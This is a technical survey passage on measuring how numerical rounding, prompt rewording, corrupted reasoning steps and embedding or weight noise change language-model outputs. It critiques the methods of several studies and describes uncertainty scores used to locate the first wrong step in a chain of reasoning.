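Larger errors don't always change the choice. If both scores rise by 0.5, the gap between them is still 0.02. According to *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a rival overtakes the leader exactly when its score rises, relative to the leader's, by more than the original gap. If the leader's score falls by 0.012 and the runner-up's rises by 0.012, the runner-up wins by 0.004.

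Du and colleagues compared BF16 and FP16 runs of the 1.1-billion-parameter model TinyLlama. A typical score differed by 0.026 between the two formats, which is enough to reverse a margin of 0.02 but not a margin of 5. On 100 GSM8K problems, they looked at the token where the two runs diverged, or at a comparable token if the runs never diverged. The average margin was 0.04 where the runs diverged and 5.7 where they agreed. Part of that contrast is expected, since a small error can only reverse a small margin. The hidden-state errors are more informative. They were no larger where the runs diverged, so their size did not explain which tokens flipped.

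In BF16, many margins are exactly zero. Yuan and colleagues show two runs of the same prompt that diverged between "know" and "have". The probabilities were 49.75% and 43.91% in one run, and 46.64% and 46.65% in the other. The first pair corresponds to a logit margin of 0.125, which is exactly one BF16 step for scores between 16 and 32. The second pair is a tie, apart from rounding in the printed figures, so a single step was enough to remove the lead of "know". BF16 cannot represent a margin of 0.02 between two scores near 20, so anyone who records margins should calculate the final scores in FP32.

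The risk of a flip grows with the length of the output. If each token has a 0.1% chance of flipping, the chance of at least one flip in 2,000 tokens is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. In 256 tokens it is 23%.

Real flips are less evenly spread than this calculation assumes. On GSM8K, 59 of TinyLlama's 100 outputs diverged within Du and colleagues' 256-token limit, a rate of about 0.35% per token if every output reached the limit. At that constant rate, about 16 would have diverged by token 50, but 33 did. Some prompts seem to produce near-ties between candidate tokens early while others produce few, so extrapolating a constant rate to longer outputs probably overstates how many would diverge.

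### How often the text and the answer change

Du and colleagues tested six models of up to 7 billion parameters on three sets of problems and found that switching between BF16 and FP16 on the same hardware changed the output text for 49 to 100% of prompts. The range was 59 to 82% without the least affected model and some Qwen models that handled the change of format especially badly.

A changed token doesn't always change the outcome. TinyLlama's text matched on 41% of GSM8K problems, but its final number matched on 58%. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, Qwen2.5-3B's text matched on only 26% of problems, but on 98% both programs passed the tests or both failed.

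Results on GSM8K were less reassuring for the same Qwen model. Switching between BF16 and FP16 changed whether its answer was correct on 19 of 100 problems. It solved 9 problems only in BF16 and 10 only in FP16, so its accuracy was 27% in BF16 and 28% in FP16. Comparing only the accuracies would miss almost all of this instability. With Llama-3.2-3B, which solved 66% of the problems, correctness changed on only 2%. A more accurate model may have fewer answers that are close to flipping, but two models are too few to establish that.

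Yuan and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, under twelve combinations of hardware and batch size. In BF16, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the twelve settings. The length of its output on a given problem had an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens. Both standard deviations were zero in FP32.

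The standard deviation of 9 points is surprisingly large, because it is what one would expect if a coin toss decided each of the 30 answers, and the model presumably gets some problems consistently right or wrong. Either chance widened the spread or some settings did consistently worse than others. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the standard deviation was only 1 point, even though the text differed between at least two of the twelve settings on over 90% of problems. In FP32, the text differed on 2.2% of problems. Length may explain much of the greater variation in reasoning models, which could write up to 32,768 tokens, compared with 2,048 for the others.

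Zhu and colleagues measured changes in outcomes on a larger scale, with 4,500 medical, legal and financial problems, five models of 8 to 32 billion parameters and three types of processor. They compared each answer with that of an FP32 reference run. The flip rate was 8 to 17% in BF16, 4 to 6% in FP16 and at most 0.01% in FP32. The BF16 and FP16 rates are large enough to distort a study of sensitivity. If rewording a prompt changed 10% of a model's answers in BF16, rounding alone might account for many of the changes. But two BF16 runs might disagree with each other more or less often than with FP32, so a study needs to measure its own baseline.

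### Reducing the error

Running the whole model in FP32 nearly eliminates these differences, but Zhu and colleagues found that it made generation 4 to 13 times slower. Du and colleagues tested a faster method that repeats only the last multiplication in FP32, the one that turns the final hidden state into scores, when the margin is below 0.001. This raised the share of identical outputs from 41% to 63% on GSM8K and by 25 percentage points on two sets of programming problems, while adding less than 4% to the running time.

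The remedy seems to work mostly by breaking BF16 ties. Of the 59 GSM8K prompts that diverged, 30 had an exact tie. The remedy triggered on 30 and fixed 22. On the other 29, the margin at the point of divergence was above the threshold because the hidden states had already drifted apart. Repeating the multiplication at every token was slower and no more effective. The remedy gave no benefit when the model processed eight or more requests at once, so it is less useful on a busy server.

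Zhu and colleagues propose HEAL, which corrects errors throughout the network by representing each higher-precision number as a pair of 16-bit numbers. It reduced flip rates to 0.1% or less and made generation roughly 70 to 120% slower. Even full FP32 is usually fast enough for an experiment on a few hundred prompts. With either method, though, the results exclude most of the model's rounding error, so they may understate how often the 16-bit version that people use will change its answer.

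### How tiny steps inflate the measured sensitivity

Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, studied what happens when the perturbation approaches the size of the rounding error. They shifted the input embeddings of Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B by controlled amounts, mostly in FP32, and divided the change in the final hidden state by the size of the shift. They describe three regimes:

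- In the constant regime, rounding erases the perturbation and the output is identical to the last bit.
- In the chaotic regime, the perturbation survives but rounding errors dominate its effect. The output changes by a similar amount whichever direction the experimenter chooses.
- In the signal-dominated regime, the perturbation outweighs the rounding errors, and directions that the Jacobian stretches more produce larger changes.

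They also moved the input in a long series of tiny steps and calculated the sensitivity at each step. Most steps didn't change the output, but a few made it jump, so the median sensitivity was zero for both models while the mean ranged from about 260,000 to 8.8 million.

Suppose an experimenter takes 1,000 steps of 10⁻¹² each, and rounding makes the output jump by 0.0001 at one step and leaves it unchanged at the rest. Dividing the jump by such a small step gives a sensitivity of 0.0001 / 10⁻¹², or 100 million, at that step. Over all the steps, the median sensitivity is zero and the mean is 100,000.

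The same effect distorts a single measurement. In the next example, the model actually multiplies the size of a perturbation by 600. Any perturbation large enough not to be rounded away also changes the rounding errors, which adds 0.0001 to the change in the output.

| Size of perturbation | True effect | Added by rounding | Measured sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 0.6 | 0.0001 | 600.1 |
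| 10⁻⁶ | 0.0006 | 0.0001 | 700 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.000006 | 0.0001 | 10,600 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.00000006 | 0.0001 | 1,000,600 |
| 10⁻¹² | erased | none | 0 |

Islam and colleagues had a milder version of this problem. A single estimate of sensitivity came out above 900, although the Jacobian's largest stretch was 615. They added different random noise of about 10⁻⁹ to each of several runs and averaged the outputs before calculating the change. The noise changes the rounding errors from run to run, so they largely cancel in the average. With ten runs, the estimate fell to about 600.

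To see whether such small changes could affect a token, they took the prompt "The capital of France is" and shifted its embedding until the top two tokens were almost tied. They tested a grid of nearby points spaced 10⁻¹⁰ apart. The top token differed in about 16% of pairs of neighbouring points, and the grid split into roughly 800 separate regions. If the boundary between the two tokens were a straight line, fewer than 1% of pairs would differ.

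This experiment shows how irregular the boundary is at that scale, but it relied on an artificial tie. In the tests on ordinary prompts, the average margin was between 0.5 and 1, while the hidden state moved by at most 0.015 in total, so the next token was rarely at risk of changing. Islam and colleagues also suggest that rounding explains much of the failure rate of multi-agent systems, but they did not test any.

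The boundaries between the regimes depend on the number format, so no single perturbation size is safe for every experiment. The chaotic regime begins at larger perturbations in BF16 than in FP32, and at smaller ones in a 64-bit format.

### The dispute over deterministic inference

Engineers can remove much of this variation by making the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines Lab developed routines that do this, and LMSYS built them into SGLang. The main drawback is that they run more slowly. In one test, described in an OpenAI community forum discussion of *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, they increased the time for a task from 26 seconds to 42.

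Thinking Machines Lab argues for determinism on the grounds that science depends on reproducible results. Determinism helps sensitivity experiments because, if unperturbed runs are identical, any difference in a perturbed run must come from the perturbation and its effect on rounding, not from other users' requests.

*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues that determinism should not be the default because it hides risks. A greedy test examines only one of the many outputs a model could give. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of giving a harmful answer to some prompt, but its greedy answer is safe. A greedy test would miss this risk, but someone who samples 16 answers has about a 15% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁶) of getting at least one harmful answer.

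The arithmetic is correct, but the paper's evidence for the size of the problem is weak. For example, it lists a distilled DeepSeek model as giving harmful answers to 3% of attack prompts under greedy decoding and to 28% with eight samples. According to the caption, these figures come from simulations, so they don't show how often greedy decoding misses harmful answers in real models.

The argument is also mainly about greedy decoding, which is a separate choice from deterministic software. A server that always adds numbers in the same order can still sample at temperature 1, and if the experimenter also fixes the random seeds, it will reproduce the same 16 samples. Joshi and colleagues themselves accept deterministic modes for debugging, regression tests (which check whether an update has changed a system's behaviour) and some kinds of training. They would rather developers aim for stable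 probabilities and meanings than identical text.

Their warning does apply to experiments that run each prompt once on a deterministic system. An answer that depends on a near-tie will look repeatable on such a system, even though a different batch size could change it. Determinism helps identify the cause of a change, but the experimenter still has to vary the conditions to find out how easily the answer changes.

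### Choosing and reporting the size

The experimenter should first record the number format, processors, software version and batch size, then run each unperturbed prompt several times with these settings fixed. If the output varies, something in the setup is uncontrolled. Even if the output is identical every time, rounding may still affect it. Du and colleagues always got the same output when they repeated a run in the same format, but most outputs differed between formats. A perturbation can alter rounding throughout the network much as a change of format or batch size does. The baseline should therefore include runs in which only the rounding changes, such as runs with different batch sizes.

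The experimenter next increases the size of the perturbation tenfold at a time, trying several random directions at each size, and divides the change in the final hidden state by the size of the perturbation. If this ratio is zero, rounding has erased the perturbation. If it grows about tenfold each time the perturbation shrinks tenfold, rounding errors dominate. The usable range is where the ratio stays roughly level. Above that range it drifts again, because the perturbation is too large for the model's response to be proportional to it. To check the range, the experimenter can repeat the sweep in a more precise number format. The usable range should then extend to smaller perturbations, while the level of the ratio stays about the same.

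In BF16, the smallest perturbation that survives rounding can be surprisingly large. The largest perturbation that Jaca and colleagues added to their prompt embeddings had an L2 norm of 0.0005. Spread evenly over 100 tokens with 1,536 values each, that is about 0.0000013 per value. BF16 numbers near 0.01 are about 0.00006 apart, so rounding would usually erase such a change to an embedding value of that size.

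Flip rates should rise with the size of the perturbation, so the experimenter has to compare the rate at each size with the baseline rate from rounding error alone. Suppose that, on 200 problems, varying only the batch size changes 12 outcomes, while perturbations of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 change 14, 30 and 90. The result at 0.001 is indistinguishable from rounding error, but the other two are clearly above it. The study should report all three results alongside the baseline and state the range of sizes over which its conclusion holds. If one model flips more often than another at 0.01 but less often at 0.1, neither is more sensitive overall.

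## Perturbing the wording of the prompt

Rewording the prompt is the easiest perturbation to make because it doesn't require access to the model's weights or activations. Its main drawbacks are that there is no natural way to measure how large a rewording is, and that the rewording may change the problem itself.

### Making and checking variants

The experimenter starts with problems whose answers are known and writes one or more variants of each that should have the same answer. The model then answers the originals and the variants under the same settings. The experimenter extracts the final answers and counts how many outcomes changed.

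A variant that accidentally changes the problem can make the model look unstable, so checking variants matters as much as writing them. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini write paraphrases and threw out those that shared 80% or more of their words with the original. GPT-4.1-mini then judged whether both versions asked for exactly the same information, and another model checked that each entailed the other. People who compared about 1,250 pairs judged the two questions equivalent in 92 to 98% of cases, depending on the dataset. The remaining 2 to 8% matter when testing a strong model, because its total flip rate may be only a few percent.

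Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, generated 5,673 variants of 100 GSM8K problems, and automatic checks rejected 1,200 of them. Some faults are harder to catch. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an audit of 400 paraphrases. In one of the original problems, a character has five pen pals and stops writing to two of them. The paraphrase mentioned "the remaining 3", so the model no longer had to do the subtraction. Six other paraphrases broke off mid-sentence.

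Another check is to have a strong model solve both versions and compare its answers, as *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) does with Gemini 2.5 Flash. This catches rewordings that change the answer, but not those that reveal a step of the solution.

### Counting flips and subtracting reruns

Suppose a model answers 100 problems in their original wording and again after rewording.

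| Original wording | Reworded | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 70 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 |
| Wrong | Right | 6 |
| Wrong | A different wrong answer | 4 |
| Wrong | The same wrong answer | 10 |

The outcome changes on 20 problems, so the flip rate is 20%. Some studies count only changes from right to wrong, which gives 10% of all problems or 12.5% of those the model first got right. Accuracy falls by just 4 points, from 80% to 76%, so most of the flips don't show up in it, as with changes of number format.

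Tests show that rewording a prompt can change many of a model's answers even when its accuracy barely changes. *perturber* (2026), a paper about a tool for making such edits, reports that swapping easily confused words barely changed any model's accuracy but changed around fifty of each model's answers. In tests by Faghih and colleagues, the small model Qwen3-1.7B scored 16.9% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, both with the original wording and with a majority vote across wordings, but its grades under the two methods differed on 23% of the questions.

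Some answers change even when the prompt is not reworded. If 12% of answers change when the same prompt is run again and 30% change when it is reworded, only the difference of 18 percentage points can be attributed to wording. The reruns should use different batch sizes so that they also capture the effect of rounding error.

With 100 problems, the 95% interval for a flip rate of 30% is about 9 points either way (1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / 100)). The 12% is also uncertain, so if the two rates came from separate sets of 100 problems, the interval for the 18-point difference would be about 11 points either way. Measuring both rates on the same problems usually narrows that interval, and using four times as many problems halves it.

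### Why a rewording has no natural size

Measuring the size of a rewording requires choosing a distance between texts, and a change that is small under one distance can be large under another. Golsefid uses the share of characters that change, which anyone can recalculate exactly. By that measure, changing "3 apples" to "8 apples" is a tiny edit even though it changes the answer, while a faithful paraphrase can be a large edit.

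*Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (Le, Kurniawan and Lau, 2026) compares several measures of perturbation strength with human judgement. An annotator rated 96 altered questions from 0, for changes that don't affect the reasoning, to 3, for changes that clearly favour a different answer. The correlation with these ratings was −0.10 for the distance between sentence embeddings and 0.07 for the change in how predictable the text was to an older language model. Ratings from a newer language model that was given the question, the reasoning and the rating guide had a correlation of 0.89 with the annotator's.

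The annotator was rating how much a change matters to a particular problem, which depends on the problem as well as the words changed. Swapping a name doesn't affect the answer to most arithmetic problems, but it can if the problem asks how many letters the name has. Even changes rated 0 often flipped more than 20% of answers in the four small models that Le and colleagues tested.

A Lyapunov exponent over prompts is hard to calculate because its value depends on how the experimenter measures the size of a rewording. Suppose two runs are a distance of 1 apart after 20 tokens. If the experimenter counts the rewording as a starting gap of 0.01, the exponent is 0.23 per token, but if a different measure makes the gap 0.1, the exponent is 0.12. The experimenter can't solve this by shrinking the gap toward zero, because no edit is smaller than one character. Flip rates avoid the problem if the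 study describes the kind of rewording and doesn't claim to have measured its size.

### Flips in three small models

*Fragile Reasoning* (Han, Rizk and Santosh, 2026) uses 677 pairs of problems, each made up of a GSM8K original and a variant. The variant replaces the characters' names in 341 pairs and changes the format of numbers in the other 336, for example from "$5" to "5 dollars". The paper counts a flip when a model solves the original but not the variant.

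| Model | Names changed | Number format changed | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 27.3% | 63.1% | 45.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.5% | 43.8% | 33.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.2% | 39.6% | 28.8% |

These rates are surprisingly high for such minor changes. They appear to be shares of all pairs, so Mistral-7B must have solved at least 63.1% of the originals in the number group. But *Fragile Thoughts* (Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) cites an earlier test in which a Mistral-7B model solved only 43.7% of GSM8K. Faghih and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K. They reworded each problem more thoroughly and in several ways, yet the model's results varied on only 22% of problems.

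Rounding is unlikely to explain the gap. Han and colleagues report no rerun control, but they used FP16, which changed only 4 to 6% of outcomes in Zhu and colleagues' tests. The gap may instead come from a fault in extracting answers. A prompt containing "5 dollars" might lead a model to finish with "18 dollars" instead of "$18", and a strict rule could mark one of them wrong. That would also make number formats look more harmful than names. This is only a guess, but rescoring the saved outputs with a more tolerant rule would test it.

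Han and colleagues also looked for where in the network the failures arise. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the hidden state at every layer to show which token the model would choose if it stopped there. In Mistral-7B, the original and the variant first favoured different tokens at layer 9.1 on average for flipped pairs and at layer 11.6 for the others. In the other two models, flipped pairs also diverged about two layers earlier than the rest.

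They then measured how far apart the two predictions were at each layer. Their Cascading Amplification Index is the share of layers after the first divergence at which this distance grows. It resembles a finite-time exponent across layers but ignores how much the distance grows. In Mistral-7B, the index averaged 0.62 for flipped pairs and 0.55 for the rest. Its AUROC for distinguishing the two groups was 0.68 for Mistral-7B, 0.59 for Llama-3-8B and 0.56 for Qwen2.5-7B. Calculating the index requires running the model on both wordings, after which one can usually compare the answers directly.

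To test whether each failure could be traced to a single layer, the researchers took 60 flipped problems per model and replaced hidden states in the variant's run with those from the original's run, one layer at a time. Replacing the states at some layer restored the right answer in 43 of the 60 problems for Llama-3-8B, 3 for Mistral-7B and none for Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers call Llama's failures localized, Mistral's distributed and Qwen's entangled.

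Repair worked best on Llama-3-8B, where adding a correction to the hidden states fixed 12.2% of flips, compared with 7.2% for Qwen2.5-7B and 5.2% for Mistral-7B. Han and colleagues take this as support for their classification. But each class contains only one model, so any other difference between the models could explain the result equally well.

### Mistakes planted in the reasoning

A prompt can also contain the beginning of a solution, which lets the experimenter perturb the reasoning itself. Aravindan and Kejriwal gave 13 models partial solutions to GSM8K problems and asked the models to complete them. They corrupted the solutions in five ways, using 100 problems for each type of corruption.

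| Corruption | Average loss of accuracy, in points | Loss in Ministral 3B | Loss in GPT 5.2 | Slope with model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A false calculation | 18.0 | 58 | 7 | 0.194 |
| A switch of units | 8.6 | 33 | 8 | 0.065 |
| A false claim credited to the problem's author | 2.8 | 7 | 0 | 0.026 |
| Missing steps | 2.2 | 15 | 0 | 0.031 |
| Irrelevant extra steps | 0.4 | 6 | 0 | 0.006 |

The slope is how much more of its accuracy a model keeps when it has ten times as many parameters. For false calculations, the slope is about 19 percentage points. Larger models more often notice the mistake. When a supplied solution gave 40 − 7 as 89, Gemini 3 Flash called it a typo and used 33. GPT-4o-mini was given a total of 54 that should have been 56, and it used 54 in the rest of its answer. The slopes are rough because Aravindan and Kejriwal had to guess the sizes of several models whose makers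 don't disclose them.

The results for units partly depend on how answers were scored. When one problem asked how many minutes a job would take, GPT-4o-mini answered 9,600 seconds instead of 160 minutes, which is the right duration in the wrong unit. As the paper acknowledges, many of the problems don't specify a unit, so marking such answers wrong is debatable.

The small effect of extra steps may also come from the test's design. In one printed example, the irrelevant material mentions that Rachel is 19, which is also the answer to the problem. A model could answer correctly by copying that number, even if it failed to ignore the irrelevant material.

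An answer that survives a planted mistake isn't necessarily robust, because the mistake may not have mattered. Le and colleagues rated an existing collection of corrupted reasoning steps and found that more than half were too weak to undermine the original answer, so a model that keeps its answer after such a change is behaving correctly.

### Whether more steps dampen a perturbation

If a model reasons for longer, it could either amplify a change in the prompt or recover from it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness*, argue that more steps dampen the change but never remove it entirely. They treat reasoning as one rule f that the model applies K times, combining its current state h with the embedded prompt x. They assume the rule is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that its output can't change faster than a fixed rate:

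‖f(h₁, x₁) − f(h₂, x₂)‖ ≤ γ‖h₁ − h₂‖ + C‖x₁ − x₂‖

Each step therefore multiplies an existing difference in the state by at most γ, and the altered prompt adds at most C times its own change. For a prompt perturbation δ, they derive a limit on the difference after K steps:

‖difference after K steps‖ ≤ (Aγᴷ + C(1 − γᴷ)/(1 − γ)) × ‖δ‖

Here A is the largest possible ratio of the difference after the first step to the perturbation. They also assume γ is below 1, so the first term fades as K grows. The second term approaches C/(1 − γ), because the model uses the altered prompt again at every step.

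By the paper's definitions, the guarantee gets weaker with each step, so the formula doesn't support the claim that more steps help. Take γ = 0.5 and C = 1. Both runs begin from the same blank state, so the first step can introduce a difference of at most C × ‖δ‖, and A can't exceed 1. With A = 1, the multiplier is 1.5 after one step, 1.75 after two and 1.875 after three, and it approaches 2. The same happens for any γ between 0 and 1, with a different limit. If A could be 4 in this example, the multiplier would instead fall from 3 to 2.5 and then 2.25.

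The claim that some effect always remains doesn't follow either, because an upper limit above zero allows a lasting difference but doesn't prove there is one.

The assumptions are also questionable for generated text, because Lipschitz continuity rules out the sudden jumps caused by near-ties between tokens. Wang and colleagues also assume that differences shrink from step to step, whereas Li, Wu and colleagues assumed that they grow.

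Wang and colleagues tested their conclusions on four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions. They asked each question with many different instructions and measured the entropy of the answers, scaled so that 0 means every instruction led to the same answer. Entropy generally fell as the number of reasoning steps rose. When they told the models to use a set number of steps, up to 16, entropy fell at first and then levelled off.

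That pattern fits the claim, but the plots combine all the models and datasets. On the mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B in thinking mode had an accuracy of 77% and an entropy of 0.10, while the much older Llama2-7B had 14% and 0.48. If the better models also write more steps, the combined curve could fall even if the extra steps have no effect. Varying the length for one model on a fixed set of problems would be a fairer test.

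### Larger and newer models

Stronger models seem to cope well with careful paraphrases. In Golsefid's tests, OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini scored 98.0% on the original problems and 96.5% on paraphrases, where the most heavily altered versions counted more toward the score. Gemini 2.5 Flash dropped from 94.3% to 91.7%. Among the Qwen3 models that Faghih and colleagues tested, larger size and long reasoning each made answers more consistent, but some answers still changed when the wording did.

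In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 on six sets of multiple-choice questions. The most harmful type of paraphrase lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by an average of 0.4 points, and the most harmful change to individual words, such as typos, lowered it by 6.5 points. GPT-5's accuracy fell by 5.7 and 9.3 points, respectively, but it ran with minimal reasoning. In a separate test of Claude Opus 4.5, writing out a chain of thought only reduced the loss from the most harmful word-level changes from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

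These losses are probably somewhat too high. Romanou and colleagues ran each test once and reported the worst result in each group, and the worst of several noisy results tends to be low even if none of the changes does any harm.

They also report that differences between wordings account for more than a quarter of the variance in correctness for the commercial models, and about half for most open ones. This share differs from a flip rate because it can be large even when wording affects few questions. If a model always solves 98 of 100 questions and solves the other two on half of their wordings, the variance between wordings is 0.005 and the total variance is 0.0099. Wording then accounts for about half of the variance, although it affects only two questions.

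GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and newer models have since overtaken all of those tested here. Published flip rates for the strongest models of late 2026, with reruns as a control, are hard to find.

### Whether a flip points to an error

Few studies have tested whether a flip under rewording predicts that the answer to the original wording is wrong, but the results of Faghih and colleagues allow a rough estimate. GPT-4.1 solved 94.0% of their GSM8K problems in the original wording. The majority vote across wordings disagreed with the original answer on about 3.1% of problems and was 0.4 points less accurate. So about 1.75% of problems went from right to wrong and 1.35% from wrong to right.

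The vote therefore overturned about 22% of the wrong answers but only 2% of the right ones. When it disagreed with the original answer, that answer was wrong 43% of the time, compared with 6% overall. Disagreement is a useful warning, but it missed nearly four in five errors. For Qwen2.5-7B, the vote also overturned 22% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. These figures count a disagreement only when one answer was right and the other wrong. Comparing the answers themselves would catch more errors, because a model may give a different wrong number for each wording.

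In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) tested 16 models to see whether the consistency of a model's answers across paraphrases predicts their correctness. The average AUROC was 0.84 on SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic problems, and 0.77 on short factual questions, but only 0.55 on high-school statistics questions, barely better than guessing. Consistency across repeated runs of the original question was a slightly better predictor on all six of their benchmarks. Wu et al. suspect that some paraphrases changed the meaning of the question.

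Their own method adds an irrelevant sentence, such as one about tourists visiting a castle, before the unchanged question. It scores how much 30 answers given with such sentences differ from 30 given without them. This raised the AUROC to 0.92 on SVAMP and 0.82 on the factual questions. Some of the improvement may come from comparing two sets of answers.

On the statistics questions, even this method reached only 0.60. Wu and colleagues found a cluster of these questions that the models tended to get wrong in the same way no matter which sentence came first.

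## Perturbing embeddings and activations to find weak steps

Rewording a problem can show that an answer is unstable, but not which step of the reasoning is weak. Adding noise to the embeddings can help locate that step. The experimenter keeps the text of a response fixed and measures how much the noise changes the probability of each token. In *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations*, Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026) use such measurements to identify the sentences where a chain of thought is most likely to go wrong.

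### Scoring every token

The method starts from a finished response. The experimenter feeds the prompt and response back into the model and records the log-probability of each token given the tokens before it, then changes the embeddings slightly and records the log-probabilities again. Because the model generates no new text, every run uses the same tokens, and the experimenter can compare the log-probabilities position by position. This comparison is harder when computing exponents for generated text, because the texts of two runs can differ.

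For the random score, Wen and colleagues add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to every number in every embedding. They make 20 noisy copies and calculate how much each token's log-probability varies among them:

random score = variance of log P(token | noisy embeddings of the earlier tokens)

One pass through the model gives the probabilities of all the tokens in a noisy copy, because each probability depends only on what comes before. For small noise, the score is approximately the noise variance times the squared length of the gradient. It therefore measures how steeply the log-probability changes, much as a Jacobian does for hidden states. If s is the square root of the score, the chance that noise lowers the log-probability by at least c is about Φ(−c/s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A token's log-probability falls by at least 0.1 in about 16% of noisy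 copies when s = 0.1, but in fewer than one in a million when s = 0.02.

The adversarial score uses a deliberately harmful change instead of a random one. The software sums the log-probabilities of all tokens in the response and calculates the gradient of this total with respect to the embeddings. It then moves every number in the embeddings by 0.0001 in the direction that lowers the total.

adversarial score = log P(token) before the step − log P(token) after the step

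A token gets a high score when a change that undermines the whole response also makes that token less likely. The score is negative if the token becomes more likely.

### An improbable token that is safe

Wen and colleagues illustrate the difference from ordinary token probability with a puzzle about football players who swap positions. A Llama model correctly writes that Alice is right midfielder and that she and Claire trade places. It then wrongly writes that Claire is now left midfielder instead of right midfielder. A later sentence begins "At the end of the match". The table shows what happens to two of the tokens in one randomly perturbed copy.

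| Token | Original probability | Probability with noise | Drop in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "left" | 0.773 | 0.696 | 0.105 |
| "At" | 0.252 | 0.248 | 0.016 |

A detector based on token probability would flag "At" more readily than "left", because the model was much less sure of "At". But the main alternatives to "At" were "After" and "Now", which lead to the same statement about Claire. The main alternative to "left" was the correct word, "right", and the noise raised the probability of "right" from 0.222 to 0.295.

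"At" led "After" by a logit margin of only 0.13, and the noise changed that margin by about 0.002. "Left" led "right" by 1.25, and the noise reduced the margin to 0.86. A small margin can mean that there are several ways to phrase a sentence, but one that moves a lot under noise suggests that the choice depends on details of the earlier text, as a reasoning step usually does.

Resampling could easily miss this mistake. Wen and colleagues use a temperature of 0.2 in their main experiments. If the printed probabilities are for temperature 1, as they probably are, the model would produce "right" only about once in 500 tries at 0.2.

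### Adding noise to the weights

*TokUR* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) perturbs the model's weights instead of its embeddings. It adds noise to the matrices that determine which earlier tokens the model attends to, and restricts the noise to a few directions to save computation. Each noisy version of the model gives its own probabilities for the next token. The entropy of the averaged probabilities is the total uncertainty. Subtracting the average entropy of the individual versions leaves the part that comes from disagreement between them, known as epistemic uncertainty.

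Suppose two versions choose between two tokens. If both give each token a probability of 50%, the total is 0.69 and the disagreement is 0. If one gives 90% and 10% and the other gives 10% and 90%, the average is still 50% each, so the total is still 0.69. But each version's entropy is only 0.33, so the disagreement is 0.37.

Zhang and colleagues score a whole response by adding up the uncertainties of its tokens. With Llama-3.1-8B on 500 competition mathematics problems, summed disagreement predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.83. Self-Certainty and DeepConf, two scores based on ordinary token probabilities, reached 0.76 and 0.72. On the easier GSM8K problems, DeepConf reached 0.83 and summed disagreement 0.78.

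The method may not depend on disagreement, though. The average entropy of the noisy versions, which should be close to ordinary token entropy when the noise is small, also had an AUROC of 0.82 on the competition problems. Adding up token scores also gives longer responses higher totals, so the result may partly reflect length. Difficulty is less likely to explain the whole result. In a test of 5,500 problems at eleven difficulty levels, the AUROC was above 0.5 at every level, although it tended to fall as the problems got harder.

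### Finding the first wrong step

An overseer who suspects that a response is wrong needs to know where to look for the error. To study this, Wen and colleagues collected 300 flawed responses per dataset from each of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The two datasets were MATH, which contains competition problems, and the logic tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. GPT-5.6 marked the first wrong sentence in each response, and a human inspector who checked 180 cases agreed with it in 93.9% of them. Later mistakes didn't count, because a model can derive them confidently from the first one.

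Each sentence received the score of its most sensitive token. The table gives the percentage of responses in which the first wrong sentence was among the 10% of sentences with the highest scores.

| Score | Llama, mathematics | Qwen, mathematics | Mistral, mathematics | Llama, logic | Qwen, logic | Mistral, logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 20 | 23 | 14 | 18 | 25 | 13 |
| Weight noise (TokUR) | 27 | 26 | 28 | 27 | 29 | 25 |
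| Random embedding noise | 40 | 33 | 31 | 33 | 38 | 28 |
| Adversarial embedding step | 45 | 35 | 34 | 42 | 40 | 35 |

The adversarial score did best in all six cases, but it still missed more than half of the first mistakes. Even when the overseer read 20% of the sentences, it caught only 50 to 59% of these mistakes. The score's lead is less certain in some cases, such as Qwen on mathematics, where CCP, a method that discounts alternative tokens with the same meaning, reached 31% and the margin of error is nearly 6 points.

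Choosing 10% of the sentences at random would catch at least 10% of the mistakes. It would catch more in short responses, because the method always flags at least one sentence, which is 17% of a six-sentence response. Token entropy may therefore be little better than chance for Mistral.

Wen and colleagues also tested two newer models on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, using 100 flawed responses of about 2,000 tokens from each model. The first wrong step ranked in the top 10% by adversarial score in 32% of responses from gpt-oss-20b and 36% from Qwen3.5-27B. The figures were 18% and 28% for token entropy, and 23% and 30% for CCP, which was again the closest competitor. The margin of error is about 9 points, so the results are stronger evidence that the method still works on longer responses than of how large its lead is. They didn't test TokUR on these models because they would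 have had to adapt its weight noise to each one.

### Correct steps that could have gone wrong

A step can be correct in one run and still be fragile. In one response, Llama correctly simplified an equation to y = −2x/7 − 34/7, and the token "34" had a high score. When the model rewrote the sentence ten times, it produced 32 five times and 38 once instead of 34.

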